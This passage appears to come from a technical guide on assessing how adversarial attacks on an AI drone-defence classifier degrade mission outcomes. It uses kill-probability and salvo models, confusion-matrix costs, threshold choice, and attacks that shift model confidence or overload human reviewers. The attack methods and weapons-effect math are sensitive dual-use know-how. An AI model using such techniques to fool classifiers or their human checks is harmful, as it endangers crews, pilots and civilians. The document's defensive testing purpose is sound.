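Some models guide weapons instead of labelling targets. A missile might find its position by matching camera images to a map, for example, and an attack on the matching model would move the point where the missile lands. Weapons analysts measure the spread of such errors by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle that contains half the firing errors. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a set of teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives a formula that turns CEP into the chance of destroying the target:

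P(kill) = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the weapon destroys the target. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on the target, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The chance that a shot lands within R is then 1 − e^(−R²/(2σ²)). CEP is the radius at which this chance is one half, which makes it about 1.18σ. Substituting CEP for σ gives 1 − 0.5^(R²/CEP²).

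With a lethal radius of 10 metres, a circular error probable (CEP) of 5 metres gives a kill probability of about 0.94. A CEP of 10 metres gives 0.50, and one of 20 metres gives 0.16. An attack that doubled the CEP from 5 to 10 metres would cut the weapon's kills by nearly half. If the lethal radius were 40 metres, the same doubling would make no noticeable difference, because the weapon would destroy the target more than 99.9% of the time either way. A large warhead compensates for navigation errors much as extra looks compensate for missed detections.

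The formula assumes that the weapon destroys everything inside R and nothing outside it, with no partial damage. Washburn concedes that ruling out partial damage is often unrealistic, but notes that practically all analysis depends on it. The formula also assumes that errors are the same size in all directions. Analysts still use it when weapons miss much further along the line of flight than across it, but it is then at best approximate.

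An attack is most likely to break the assumption that the errors centre on the target. An enemy who feeds a weapon a false position can shift every shot the same distance in the same direction. The shots may land as close together as before, but around the wrong point. If testers measured CEP around the middle of the group, the formula would still give 0.94 even if every shot landed well off the target.

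With a steady offset, the chance of a kill has no simple exact formula for a weapon with a sharp lethal radius, and analysts have to calculate it numerically. Washburn does give a formula for a weapon whose effect fades gradually with distance. When the spread is equal in all directions, it simplifies to:

P(kill) = b²/(b² + σ²) × e^(−μ²/(2(b² + σ²)))

The offset is μ, and b sets how quickly the weapon's effect fades. A weapon of this type with the same total lethal area as the 10-metre weapon above (b² = 50) and a CEP of 5 metres destroys the target with probability 0.73 when there is no offset and 0.14 when the offset is 15 metres. Three shots would raise the probability to 0.98 with no offset, but only to 0.37 with the 15-metre offset.

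A crew that suspects its shots share an aiming error can fire in a pattern instead of aiming them all at the same point, but it has no reason to do this if it hasn't noticed the attack. In one of Washburn's examples, four weapons each have a lethal radius of 7.5 and share an aiming error with a standard deviation of 7.5. Aimed at the corners of a square of the right size, they destroy the target with probability 0.80, about twice the probability for one weapon alone.

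### Losses that carry over to the next raid

All of these calculations cover a single raid or a single target. Drones that get through can also hit radars and launchers, leaving the battery with less equipment for the next raid. Hughes (1992) built a simple model of this kind of loss for ships that fire missiles at each other in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*. *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995), a journal article, gives a revised account. Hughes's equations have become a standard method of understanding cruise missile combat, according to Wills (2022) in an article for the Center for Maritime Strategy.

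For the side under attack, the model amounts to one line:

Units lost = (accurate shots − units × shots each unit can stop) ÷ hits needed to disable a unit

Hughes calls the last quantity staying power. If the defenders can stop more shots than arrive, they lose nothing.

Suppose the battery has four launchers, each able to stop 2.5 drones per raid, and two hits disable a launcher. Drones attack in successive raids of ten, every drone that gets through hits a launcher, and nobody repairs launchers between raids. This simplified model uses fixed numbers where the earlier calculations used probabilities. Before any attack on its classifier, the battery can stop all ten drones in a raid, so it loses no launchers and can hold out until its interceptors run out. An attack on the classifier then cuts the number of drones each launcher can stop per raid by a fifth, from 2.5 to 2.

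| Raid | Launchers at the start | Drones stopped | Drones that get through | Launchers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Only two drones get through in the first raid, so the mission succeeds by the battery's threshold. The mission fails in the second raid, and the third destroys the battery. A team that scored only the first raid would conclude that the mission succeeded despite the attack. The classifier's accuracy is the same in all three raids, and the later losses happen because the battery lost launchers in the earlier ones.

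The outcome also depends on how much damage the launchers can take. If it took four hits to disable one, the first raid to fail would be the third instead of the second. Hughes argues that ship designers should value staying power more because bad tactics and other details of a battle affect it less than any other feature of a ship. Staying power doesn't depend on the classifier either.

The basic equation has no term for a classifier, but Hughes's extended version multiplies the defenders' firepower by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how alert they are and how well they direct their fire. A similar multiplier could represent a degraded classifier, and would be 0.8 in the example above.

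### What the salvo model leaves out

Hughes assumes that defenders stop every accurate shot until they run out of capacity, and that every accurate shot after that hits. But a battery with a degraded classifier lets through any drone it labels as a bird, even when few drones are attacking and its launchers are full. The model is therefore likely to understate the harm from small raids, where it predicts no losses. Hughes also assumes that damage is proportional to hits and that attackers spread their fire evenly over the targets.

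Hughes's equation also leaves out chance. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) replaces its fixed numbers with random ones. In the paper's example, two fleets of six identical ships exchange missiles, and Hughes's equation predicts that both fleets are wiped out. Armstrong's model also gives an average of zero survivors before any rounding, but the standard deviation is more than two ships, so some ships survive in nearly half of battles. Armstrong concluded that the two models give similar averages, but that the average alone can be highly misleading about the likely result.

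Armstrong also found that a stronger force should seek predictable battles and a weaker one unpredictable battles. The example of a battery facing raids of identical drones fits this pattern, since a weak battery's chance of success rose from 0.14 to 0.53 when its successes and failures tended to occur together. However, Armstrong treats each ship's performance as independent, so the model doesn't cover a fault that affects the whole fleet at once.

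Hughes's equations are better suited to comparing two versions of a force under the same assumptions than to forecasting battles, and he did not offer them as forecasts. He cites a thesis by Thomas Beall, who tested simple models like these against 14 battles from the two world wars. The models reproduced the results well when Beall entered what had actually happened, such as which ships fired, when they fired and how often they hit. Without those facts, Hughes writes, a model of any complexity cannot predict. A consequence score compares a healthy battery with an attacked one, so the equations suit it, but testing has to establish whether their inputs can be trusted.

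### Equal losses of accuracy, unequal consequences

A larger loss of accuracy can do less harm than a smaller one. If the battery's looks always give the same result, an attack that lowers single-look detection by ten points, from 0.90 to 0.80, cuts the chance of mission success from 0.70 to about 0.49. If the looks are independent, a thirty-point loss cuts the chance of success from 0.88 to 0.77. The smaller loss lowers the chance of success about twice as much, so ranking the two attacks by lost accuracy would put them in the wrong order.

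Simulated driving gives a similar result. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests in which a self-driving car followed another vehicle while the experimenters varied how often, and for how long, the car failed to detect it. The length of these gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a crash if each gap was short enough.

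Raid size also matters. The table below uses the battery whose looks always agree, and the mission still fails if more than three drones get through.

| Drones in the raid | Chance of success, healthy | Chance of success, attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.15 | Under 0.01 | 0.15 |

Against five drones, the battery has enough spare capacity to make up for much of the accuracy it loses. Against 20, it would usually lose even without the attack on its AI, so the attack can't lower its chance of winning by much. The attack does the most harm between these sizes, where an undegraded battery wins most raids but by a small margin. A team could make the same attack look mild by choosing a raid that is easy or nearly impossible to defeat. It should therefore fix the raid size before calculating anything and use the same raid for every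 attack it compares.

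## Which errors matter most: missed targets, false alarms or wrong identifications?

The calculations so far have counted only missed drones. A classifier can also mistake a bird for a drone, which makes the battery waste an interceptor, or mistake a friendly aircraft for a drone, which can lead the battery to kill a pilot. An attack may increase only one of these errors, so the team has to find out which errors increased before it can score the attack.

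### Why one accuracy figure hides the damage

Suppose the battery's sensors form 1,000 tracks in a night: 10 hostile drones, 20 friendly aircraft and 970 birds. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many objects of each true kind received each label. For the healthy classifier, in whole tracks, it looks like this:

| True kind | Labelled hostile | Labelled friendly | Labelled bird |
|---|---|---|---|
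| Hostile drone (10) | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly aircraft (20) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Bird (970) | 10 | 0 | 960 |

The detection probability is 9 out of 10, and the false alarm rate is 10 out of 990, or about 1%. Accuracy, the share of all tracks labeled correctly, is 989 out of 1,000, or 98.9%.

Nearly all of that figure comes from birds. A classifier that called every hostile drone a bird and made no other mistake would score 99.0%, slightly better than the healthy one, and the battery would never fire. A classifier that missed six drones and raised five false alarms would make 11 errors and score 98.9%, the same as the healthy one. The attack in the previous section, which cut detection probability from 0.90 to 0.60, reduces the number of correct labels by three in 1,000.

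People who work with AI advice can also differ in how much evidence they require. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a 2026 paper on AI decision support, describes a hypothetical case in which two forensic analysts use different AI tools to pick out suspects from thousands of files. An analyst who accepts weaker evidence risks more false accusations, even if overall accuracy remains high.

The Department of Defense's 2024 test manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as separate measures of an AI model, and requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors once the model is part of a larger system. The manual doesn't include a method for weighing one kind of error against another.

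### The cost of each error

To do that weighing, the team can draw up a second table with the same rows and columns, and fill in what each outcome costs:

| True kind | Labelled hostile | Labelled friendly | Labelled bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile drone | No loss | The drone gets through | The drone gets through |
| Friendly aircraft | The battery fires on its own side | No loss | The crew loses sight of a friendly flight |
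| Bird | One interceptor and some of the crew's time | The crew sees a flight that doesn't exist | No loss |

Multiplying the number of errors of each type by the harm one such error does to the mission, then adding the results, gives the total harm from the classifier's errors. Subtracting the total without the attack from the total under attack gives the harm the attack added.

How much an error matters depends on the job the model does. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University argued this in *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, its response to a draft vocabulary for attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2019) that NIST has since replaced. SEI gives the example of a model that counts people in video. If the model fails to count someone at a door that requires a badge and a PIN, an intruder could follow an employee inside. In a pharmacy queue, the same failure breaks no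 security rule, because anyone may enter the shop.

SEI then supposes that winter hats make the model miss people. A hat is a security risk at the door, but in the shop it is only a weakness in the model, even if an adversary designed it to fool the camera. SEI's "no impact" for the shop refers only to security, since the pharmacy would still get a worse estimate of how many staff it needs.

If an airfield used the battery's classifier to count birds near a runway, labelling a drone as a bird would add one to the count. An assessor who gave this error the same severity score at the airfield as at the battery would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

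### Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

Signal detection theory is the standard method for choosing a decision threshold from such costs. Researchers first developed it for radar in the Second World War (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022, *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*). It assumes that each object produces some amount of evidence, and that real targets produce more on average than other objects. The two ranges overlap, so no threshold perfectly separates targets from other objects.

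Suppose the evidence on a track gives a probability p that it is a hostile drone. Ignoring the track costs p × C(miss) on average, where C(miss) is the cost of letting a drone through. Firing costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) on average. Firing is cheaper when:

p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a 2026 paper about analysts who sort computer-security alerts, uses the same formula. If missing a drone is 15 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, the battery should fire at any track with more than a 1 in 16 chance of being hostile. Most tracks just above that threshold are birds, but firing at them all does less harm on average than holding fire.

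The base rate, the share of all tracks that really are hostile, enters through p. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives a version that separates the two. Leaving out the benefits of correct answers, which he also counts, the rule is to fire when:

P(evidence if hostile) ÷ P(evidence if harmless) ≥ (harmless tracks ÷ hostile tracks) × (C(false alarm) ÷ C(miss))

For the battery, the right-hand side is 99 × 1/15, or 6.6, so the evidence must be at least 6.6 times as likely to come from a drone as from something harmless. If one track in ten were hostile, the threshold would be 0.6. The threshold should be higher when targets are rare, but lower when a miss would do more harm. Landy gives the example of a baggage screener, who rarely sees a bomb but must not miss one.

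The team can also work backwards from a threshold to how bad it assumes each error to be. In signal detection theory, d′ ("d prime") measures how well a classifier separates targets from everything else. It is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detection probability of 0.90 with a 1% false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 3.6. The threshold is then almost exactly 6.6, so whoever set it was treating a missed drone as 15 times as bad as a false alarm, knowingly or not. The invented classifier is unusually good. Scurich and colleagues list medical, legal and forecasting tests, most with a d′ between 1 and 2, and note that 3 or more is rare.

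Suppose an attack raises the false alarm rate to 5% while detection stays at 0.90. Lowering the threshold alone would also have raised detection, so d′ must have fallen, to about 2.9. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 15, a night's errors total about 25 before the attack and 65 after it. A crew that knew about the attack could reduce the total to about 48 by raising the threshold. This would lower the false alarm rate to 1.8%, but also lower detection to 0.79.

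The crew could therefore undo some of the damage, but only if it noticed the attack and chose a good threshold. Landy cites evidence that people are bad at choosing a threshold when targets are very rare or very common. The consequence score should use the threshold the crew would have that night, since the best possible threshold shows only how much better the crew could do.

### Five times as many false alarms

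The same attack greatly changes the battery's precision because so few of its tracks are hostile. The first two rows below show the battery's 1,000 tracks, and the last two show the same classifier on a test set in which half the tracks are hostile.

| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | False alarm rate | Drones recognised | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | About 10 | 48% |
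| 10 | 5% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 500 | 5% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Developers often test on balanced sets like the one in the last two rows because they need many examples of each kind. A team that saw only those results would conclude that the attack lowered precision by four points. In use, the attack reduces the share of reports that are correct from about half to less than one in six.

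The effect on the mission depends on how many interceptors the battery has. Suppose it has 40 and can't reload before morning. It fires one at every track labelled hostile, and each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of hitting. Before the AI is attacked, the battery fires about 19 during the night, so it has enough for every drone it recognises. It stops each drone with probability 0.72, and the chance that at most three get through is 0.70, as in the previous section.

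After the attack, about 59 tracks carry the hostile label and the battery can fire at only 40 of them. If the drones arrive at random times among the birds, the battery fires at about two thirds of the drones it recognises. It then stops each drone with probability 0.49, and its chance of success falls to roughly 0.16. When looks always agree, cutting detection from 0.90 to 0.60 lowered the chance of success to 0.14. The two attacks do almost the same harm, although the false-alarm attack causes no missed detections.

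With 80 interceptors, the battery would nearly always have enough, and its chance of success would stay close to 0.70. But it would have about 21 left in the morning instead of 61, which would weaken its defense against the next raid. Timing also matters, because if all ten drones came at the end of the night, a battery with 40 interceptors would probably have already fired them all at birds.

A crew could save interceptors by checking each report by eye before firing. At a minute per check, the attack would raise the time spent checking from about 19 minutes a night to about an hour. The crew may not have time for every check, because the checks wouldn't be spread evenly through the night and a raid may last only ten minutes.

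The crew may also stop believing the reports. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 paper on human oversight, treats watching an AI system as a signal detection task, in which people's prior beliefs and the errors they fear affect how they read the evidence. An operator who has looked at fifty birds since dusk has good reason to expect another. If the crew dismissed one in five reports of real drones, the effective detection probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.72 and the chance of success from 0.70 to about 0.32, even with plenty of interceptors. A team should ask operators how they would react to so many false reports, because the classifier's figures don't measure this.

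### Friendly aircraft and civilians

A different attack might make the classifier label half of the friendly aircraft as hostile without changing how it labels birds. Ten more tracks in 1,000 would then get the wrong label.

| | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Friendly aircraft labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 98.9% | 1% | 0 of 20 |
| Attack on bird labels | 94.9% | 5% | 0 of 20 |
| Attack on friendly labels | 97.9% | 2% | 10 of 20 |

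The attack on bird labels is worse on both accuracy and false alarm rate, but only the last column shows that the other attack could kill friendly pilots. A battery that fired automatically at all ten aircraft would hit about eight, but someone would probably stop it after the first hit. The number of deaths therefore depends on how quickly the crew learns what it has hit.

For this reason, testers should report the error rate on friendly aircraft separately, together with the number of friendly tracks they tested. If they find no errors on 20 friendly tracks, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 14%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they need about 300 friendly tracks without an error.

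The battery's classifier has no label for civilian aircraft, so it must label an airliner or a medical helicopter as a hostile drone, a friendly aircraft or a bird. If the testers never include a civilian aircraft, the confusion matrix has no row for it and can't show the error. The matrix needs a row for every kind of object that might fly past, even if the classifier has no label for it.

Mistakenly firing on civilians is also a different kind of error from wasting an interceptor, because the law of armed conflict requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If testers knew that an attack could make the classifier confuse airliners with drones, investigators of a mistaken shootdown would ask whom the testers had told.

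Missing a real threat can be more serious than it first appears. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a hypothetical warship with an AI aid that has seen many drone swarms, all harmless. When a smaller swarm approaches, the aid does not recognise it as a threat, and the swarm attacks. Cruz and colleagues note that an enemy could arrange this by sending harmless swarms until the aid learned to ignore them.

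Cruz and colleagues also considered the ship firing on a harmless swarm, and wrote that this "may not pose an inherent safety concern". They were concerned that the enemy might retaliate. That is reasonable for an uncrewed swarm, but the same cell of the confusion matrix would also include firing on a harmless crewed aircraft, where the harm is immediate.

### What inquiries into real cases found

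The worst recent case was a missed target. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relays an Associated Press account of the Army's report, says that radar and other defences did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) cites a person familiar with the findings who told The Washington Post that none of the sensors picked up the drone and that it dived vertically onto the headquarters.

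If that is right, the failure came before any classifier could have acted. The Army recommended no discipline. Officers who were there blame the planning more than the sensors. They told the Associated Press that two generals carried out the plan to use the port despite knowing it lacked defences against drones, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*.

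In January 2024, a drone killed US troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), published the day after the attack, reported preliminary findings that the defenders may have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning to base.

A month later, a German frigate in the Red Sea made the opposite mistake. It fired two SM-2 interceptors at an American MQ-9 drone, and both missed (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). The error wasted two missiles but hurt nobody, partly because they missed and partly because an MQ-9 has no crew.

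Two other inquiries blamed people and procedures. South Korean troops tracked an unidentified drone near the border with North Korea and nearly shot it down before finding that it belonged to the US Marines. The radar and thermal sensor had both worked. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. drone nearly downed in chain-of-command breakdown*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Seoul found that an American officer had texted the flight plan to a Korean officer, who did not pass it on. The Americans had also skipped a required approval. The troops held fire because they checked the drone's shape and path after labelling it and found that they did not match those of a North Korean drone.

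On 28 September 2025, soldiers in Denmark fired at what they took for a drone over a military range. Flight-tracking data showed an airliner passing at 2,800 metres. The armed forces first said the shots came about ten minutes after it had gone, at an object much lower down. Witnesses disputed the timing, and the defence minister ordered a new report. In the revised report, described in Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, the military admitted errors and said it could not rule out that soldiers had fired while the airliner was passing.

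None of these findings traced an error to an attack on an AI model, so they are little help in estimating how often such errors would happen. They are more useful for filling in the cost table. Firing on a friendly drone in the Red Sea used up two missiles. Troops in Korea stopped one step short of firing on one and lost nothing, while in Denmark the same kind of mistake might have endangered an airliner full of passengers. A single value for "friendly labelled hostile" would fit none of these cases well, and the team should at least separate crewed from uncrewed aircraft.

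### One severity scale or two?

Defence documents differ on whether mission loss and harm to people belong on the same scale. FIPS 199 puts both under its high level, and Cruz and colleagues rated every failure on one scale from negligible to critical. MIL-STD-882E grades deaths but not mission failure. The Department of Defense's test manual lists system safety separately and uses it to help judge whether a system is effective and suitable.

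The argument for a single scale is that someone already has to trade one kind of error against another. Whoever sets a battery's threshold decides how many false alarms to accept to stop one more drone, and some of those false alarms may be friendly aircraft. Scurich and colleagues criticize aviation security officials for relying on implicit assumptions about this kind of trade-off, which may neither improve safety nor satisfy everyone affected. A common scale would force the team to state its assumption and defend it. Missed drones also kill people, as at Port Shuaiba, so even with a separate column for "harm to people", the mission column would still involve deaths. A single scale would also give a team with money for only three tests the ranked list it needs to choose them.

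Supporters of two scales can also cite Scurich and colleagues, who call the choice of an acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment". A test team has no particular authority to decide how many drones are worth one friendly pilot. Cruz and colleagues had no data on the failures they imagined and set their ratings from professional experience, so a reader can't tell how they weighed lives against ships.

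A single scale can also miss an attack completely. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label more objects of every kind as hostile. Detection rises from 0.90 to 0.98, and if the battery has plenty of interceptors, its chance of success rises from 0.70 to about 0.85. But the battery also starts firing on friendly aircraft. The attack would appear to help the battery if only the mission were scored, and on a combined scale the extra drones stopped could cancel out the aircraft lost. A commander would need to see both effects before accepting the result.

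The case for two scores is stronger, mainly because people can combine them later but can't recover them from a single combined score. However, the risk grid in the table-top exercise has only one axis for consequence. The obvious fix is to plot the higher of the two scores, but this treats a 4 for the mission and a 4 for harm as equally bad, so the person who accepts the risk should approve the wording of both scales beforehand.

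The safety standard's categories can't serve as the harm scale, because any possible death falls in the top category. The team could instead grade harm by the number of wrongly targeted aircraft an attack adds per night, which is none for the attack on bird labels and ten for the attack on friendly labels.

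## What if accuracy holds but the model's confidence shifts?

An attack can change the classifier's confidence in its labels without changing the labels, so the confusion matrix stays the same. The battery may then hold fire on a correctly labelled drone, or the crew may spend the night checking birds.

### Calibration error in a hundred tracks

To check calibration, testers compare the model's confidence with how often it is right. They rarely have enough labels at one exact confidence, so they sort labels into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

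ECE = sum over bins of (share of labels in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 tracks. It gives 60 labels a confidence of 0.95, and 57 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.70, and 28 are right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is zero, and overall accuracy is 85%. An attacker then lowers the confidence of the 60 labels to 0.60 without changing any label. Overall accuracy is still 85%, but the ECE is now 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.21.

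The attack has also put the labels in the wrong order. A crew that checks the least confident labels first would now go through 60 labels and find only three of the 15 errors. If the attacker had instead lowered every score by 0.25, the ECE would be higher, at 0.25, but the order would be intact, and a crew that knew about the attack could lower its threshold. A model that gave all 100 labels a confidence of 0.85 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help the crew choose which labels to check. The ECE is therefore a poor consequence score on its own, and the team also has to find out which decisions depend on the model's confidence.

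### Where the battery uses confidence

Suppose the battery fires only at tracks labelled hostile with a confidence of at least 0.8, and every drone it recognises normally meets that threshold. An attack lowers the confidence for a third of those drones to 0.7. The detection probability measured from the labels is still 0.90, but the battery now fires at only 60% of drones. If the classifier's looks always agree, the battery's chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.14, just as it did when the attack reduced detection. Choosing the threshold based on how harmful each type of error is does not protect against this, because that method treats the confidence as a true probability.

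Confidence also determines how much weight each source gets when software combines several. The battery has one classifier, but suppose it had separate ones for radar and camera, with independent errors. Starting from even odds, the software can multiply the odds from each. If the radar model gives a 0.9 probability of a drone (9 to 1) and the camera model gives 0.8 for a bird (1 to 4 for a drone), the combined odds are 2.25 to 1, and the software correctly labels the track a drone. If an attack raises the camera model's confidence in "bird" to 0.99, the combined odds fall to 1 to 11, and the software wrongly labels the track a bird even though neither model has changed its own label.

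Confidence can also decide which tracks a person sees. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) traces a long line of research on handing uncertain cases to people, and notes that a model's own confidence has worked quite well as the test of uncertainty. *PairAudit* (2026) describes reviewers with a fixed budget who start with the least confident predictions and stop when the budget runs out, leaving the rest unreviewed. An attacker can exploit this by raising the confidence of wrong labels so that nobody looks at them, or by lowering the confidence of right ones so that reviewers use up their budget on them.

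### Attacks that leave accuracy alone

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to photographs that left the model's labels unchanged but raised its confidence when it was wrong and lowered it when it was right. One image classifier's accuracy stayed at 77.67%, but when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, almost all of the 20% of labels it was most confident in were wrong. They also attacked a model designed to reject cases it was unsure about. Its error rate on the cases it accepted rose from 0.67% to about 8%, while its overall accuracy stayed the same.

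Their method requires the attacker to know the correct label for each input, which they call a weakness for large attacks. This is less of an obstacle for an enemy attacking with drones, because it already knows the correct label for its own drones.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested classifiers on several image collections, including German traffic signs, on which one model had an accuracy of 97.2% and an average confidence of 0.98. An attack that left the predicted labels unchanged lowered average confidence to 0.59 and raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.396. The opposite attack raised average confidence to 0.998 and the ECE only to 0.029. The second attack could still do harm, because with average confidence that high, the model's confidence in its few wrong labels must have averaged more than 0.9. A rule that sent doubtful signs to a person would therefore have caught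 hardly any of them.

Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For signs that started near 90% confidence, attackers needed an average of about 12 queries to the model to lower confidence by ten points and about 99 to raise it by ten. A detector that recognised ordinary attacks on the signs with 98% accuracy was 79% accurate against attacks that lowered confidence and 50.5% accurate, about the same as chance, against those that raised it. Its accuracy was at least 93% when the attacker had used full access to the model.

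Combining models did not fully protect against the attack. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of two different classifiers and aimed the attack at one. The pair's average confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.71 in one version and to 0.64 in another. In the second version, the ECE was only 0.048. Since the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, the pair's accuracy must have fallen below 0.70.

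In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), keeping only the cases a model was most certain about gave high accuracy before the attack but much lower accuracy at every certainty cut-off afterwards. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which covers language models that state how sure they are, reports that models that were better calibrated before an attack were no less vulnerable to it.

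*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on models that classify items by their connections, such as bank accounts by their transactions. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack succeeded on all 100 targets and lowered confidence by 0.36 on average. Raising confidence worked less consistently than they claim, since the expected calibration error (ECE) rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations of data and calibration method they list.

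They also show that lowering confidence can cause a larger calibration error in a more accurate model. An attacker can lower confidence only to 1/K, where K is the number of possible labels, and the ECE then equals accuracy minus 1/K. For the battery's classifier, with three labels and 98.9% accuracy, that limit is 0.66.

Crews also can't rely on a drop in confidence to reveal an attack that does change the labels. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), one model's accuracy over 1,440 tasks fell from 94.8% to 36.8% when the experimenters planted false conclusions in its material, but its average confidence was still 83.4%. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that, on most of 16 datasets, an image model became more certain as its accuracy fell.

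The studies by Galil, Obadinma, Dang and their colleagues all altered digital files rather than putting a painted object in front of a sensor. They show that an attack can shift a model's confidence while its accuracy holds, but not how large the shift would be in a battlefield attack.

### Forty reviews an hour

Suppose the battery sends any track with a confidence below some mark to an operator, who needs two minutes to check it. Normally five tracks an hour need a check, which is ten minutes of work. An attack then lowers the classifier's confidence on ordinary tracks, mostly birds, and 40 tracks an hour need one. That is 80 minutes of work in every hour, so a single operator can never clear the queue. (An enemy can't repaint birds, so an attack like this would have to come through the training data or the sensor feed.)

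The trouble starts well before the workload reaches 60 minutes. If tracks arrive at random and every check takes exactly two minutes, the waits are:

| Tracks to check per hour | Work per hour | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 40 | 80 minutes | Grows by about 20 minutes every hour |

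At 25 tracks an hour the operator is keeping up, but a five-minute wait is half of a ten-minute raid.

To work out how the queue affects the mission, the team needs to know what the battery does while a track waits for review. Suppose it holds fire until someone has checked the track, and a third of the drones it recognises normally fall below the confidence threshold. Before the attack, the operator can check three such drones in about six minutes. After an hour of the attack, these drones join a queue about 20 minutes long, and the raid is over before anyone checks them. The battery then fires at 60% of the drones, and its chance of success is again 0.14, even though the attacker hasn't changed the label or confidence of any drone.

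If the crew understands what is happening, it has some options. It could check tracks labelled hostile first, which would catch those three drones but leave any drone labelled as a bird at the back of the queue. It could fire on the label when nobody has time to check, but it would then also fire on any friendly aircraft labelled hostile. A second operator, if the unit has one to spare, would reduce the workload to 40 minutes each. Scoring this attack by the classifier's accuracy would show no effect, so the test report needs the number of reviews per hour before and after the attack.

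### How people respond to AI advice

Even when a case reaches a person, that person may not correct the model. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and their case studies include US Army and Navy air-defence incidents.

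*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment here, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. A battery crew trained for a week on a new classifier might well know just enough about AI to be prone to automation bias.

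Soldiers may differ from the public. Commenting on a later study of military cadets, Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that cadets' training is probably not representative of the US military.

People can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that participants under-responded to AI predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Such under-response would reduce the effect of an attack that makes the model wrong. But participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so an attack that raises confidence in wrong labels may make human reviewers less likely to catch the errors. The best policy they found automates the cases where the AI is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people, which is sensible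 as long as nobody has tampered with the AI's confidence.

Both experiments measured real people, but the fact-checkers worked online, not in a raid, and neither tested an attack on a model's confidence.

### A simulated operator

In the position paper *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) model attacks on a person and an AI working together. They argue that fooling the model is not enough for an attack to succeed, because the wrong answer must also become the final decision. An analysis that ignores the person will therefore overstate the damage.

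In their simulation, the pair handles ten tasks in a row. The AI is right 80% of the time and the person 90%. The person has a reliance score, which rises when the AI does well and falls when it does badly. At 0.7 or above, the person accepts the AI's answer without forming a separate one, and below that uses their own. The most effective attacker struck only two of the ten tasks, since further attacks mostly taught the person to stop relying on the AI. (How trust wears down when a model fails now and then is a matter for the next section.)

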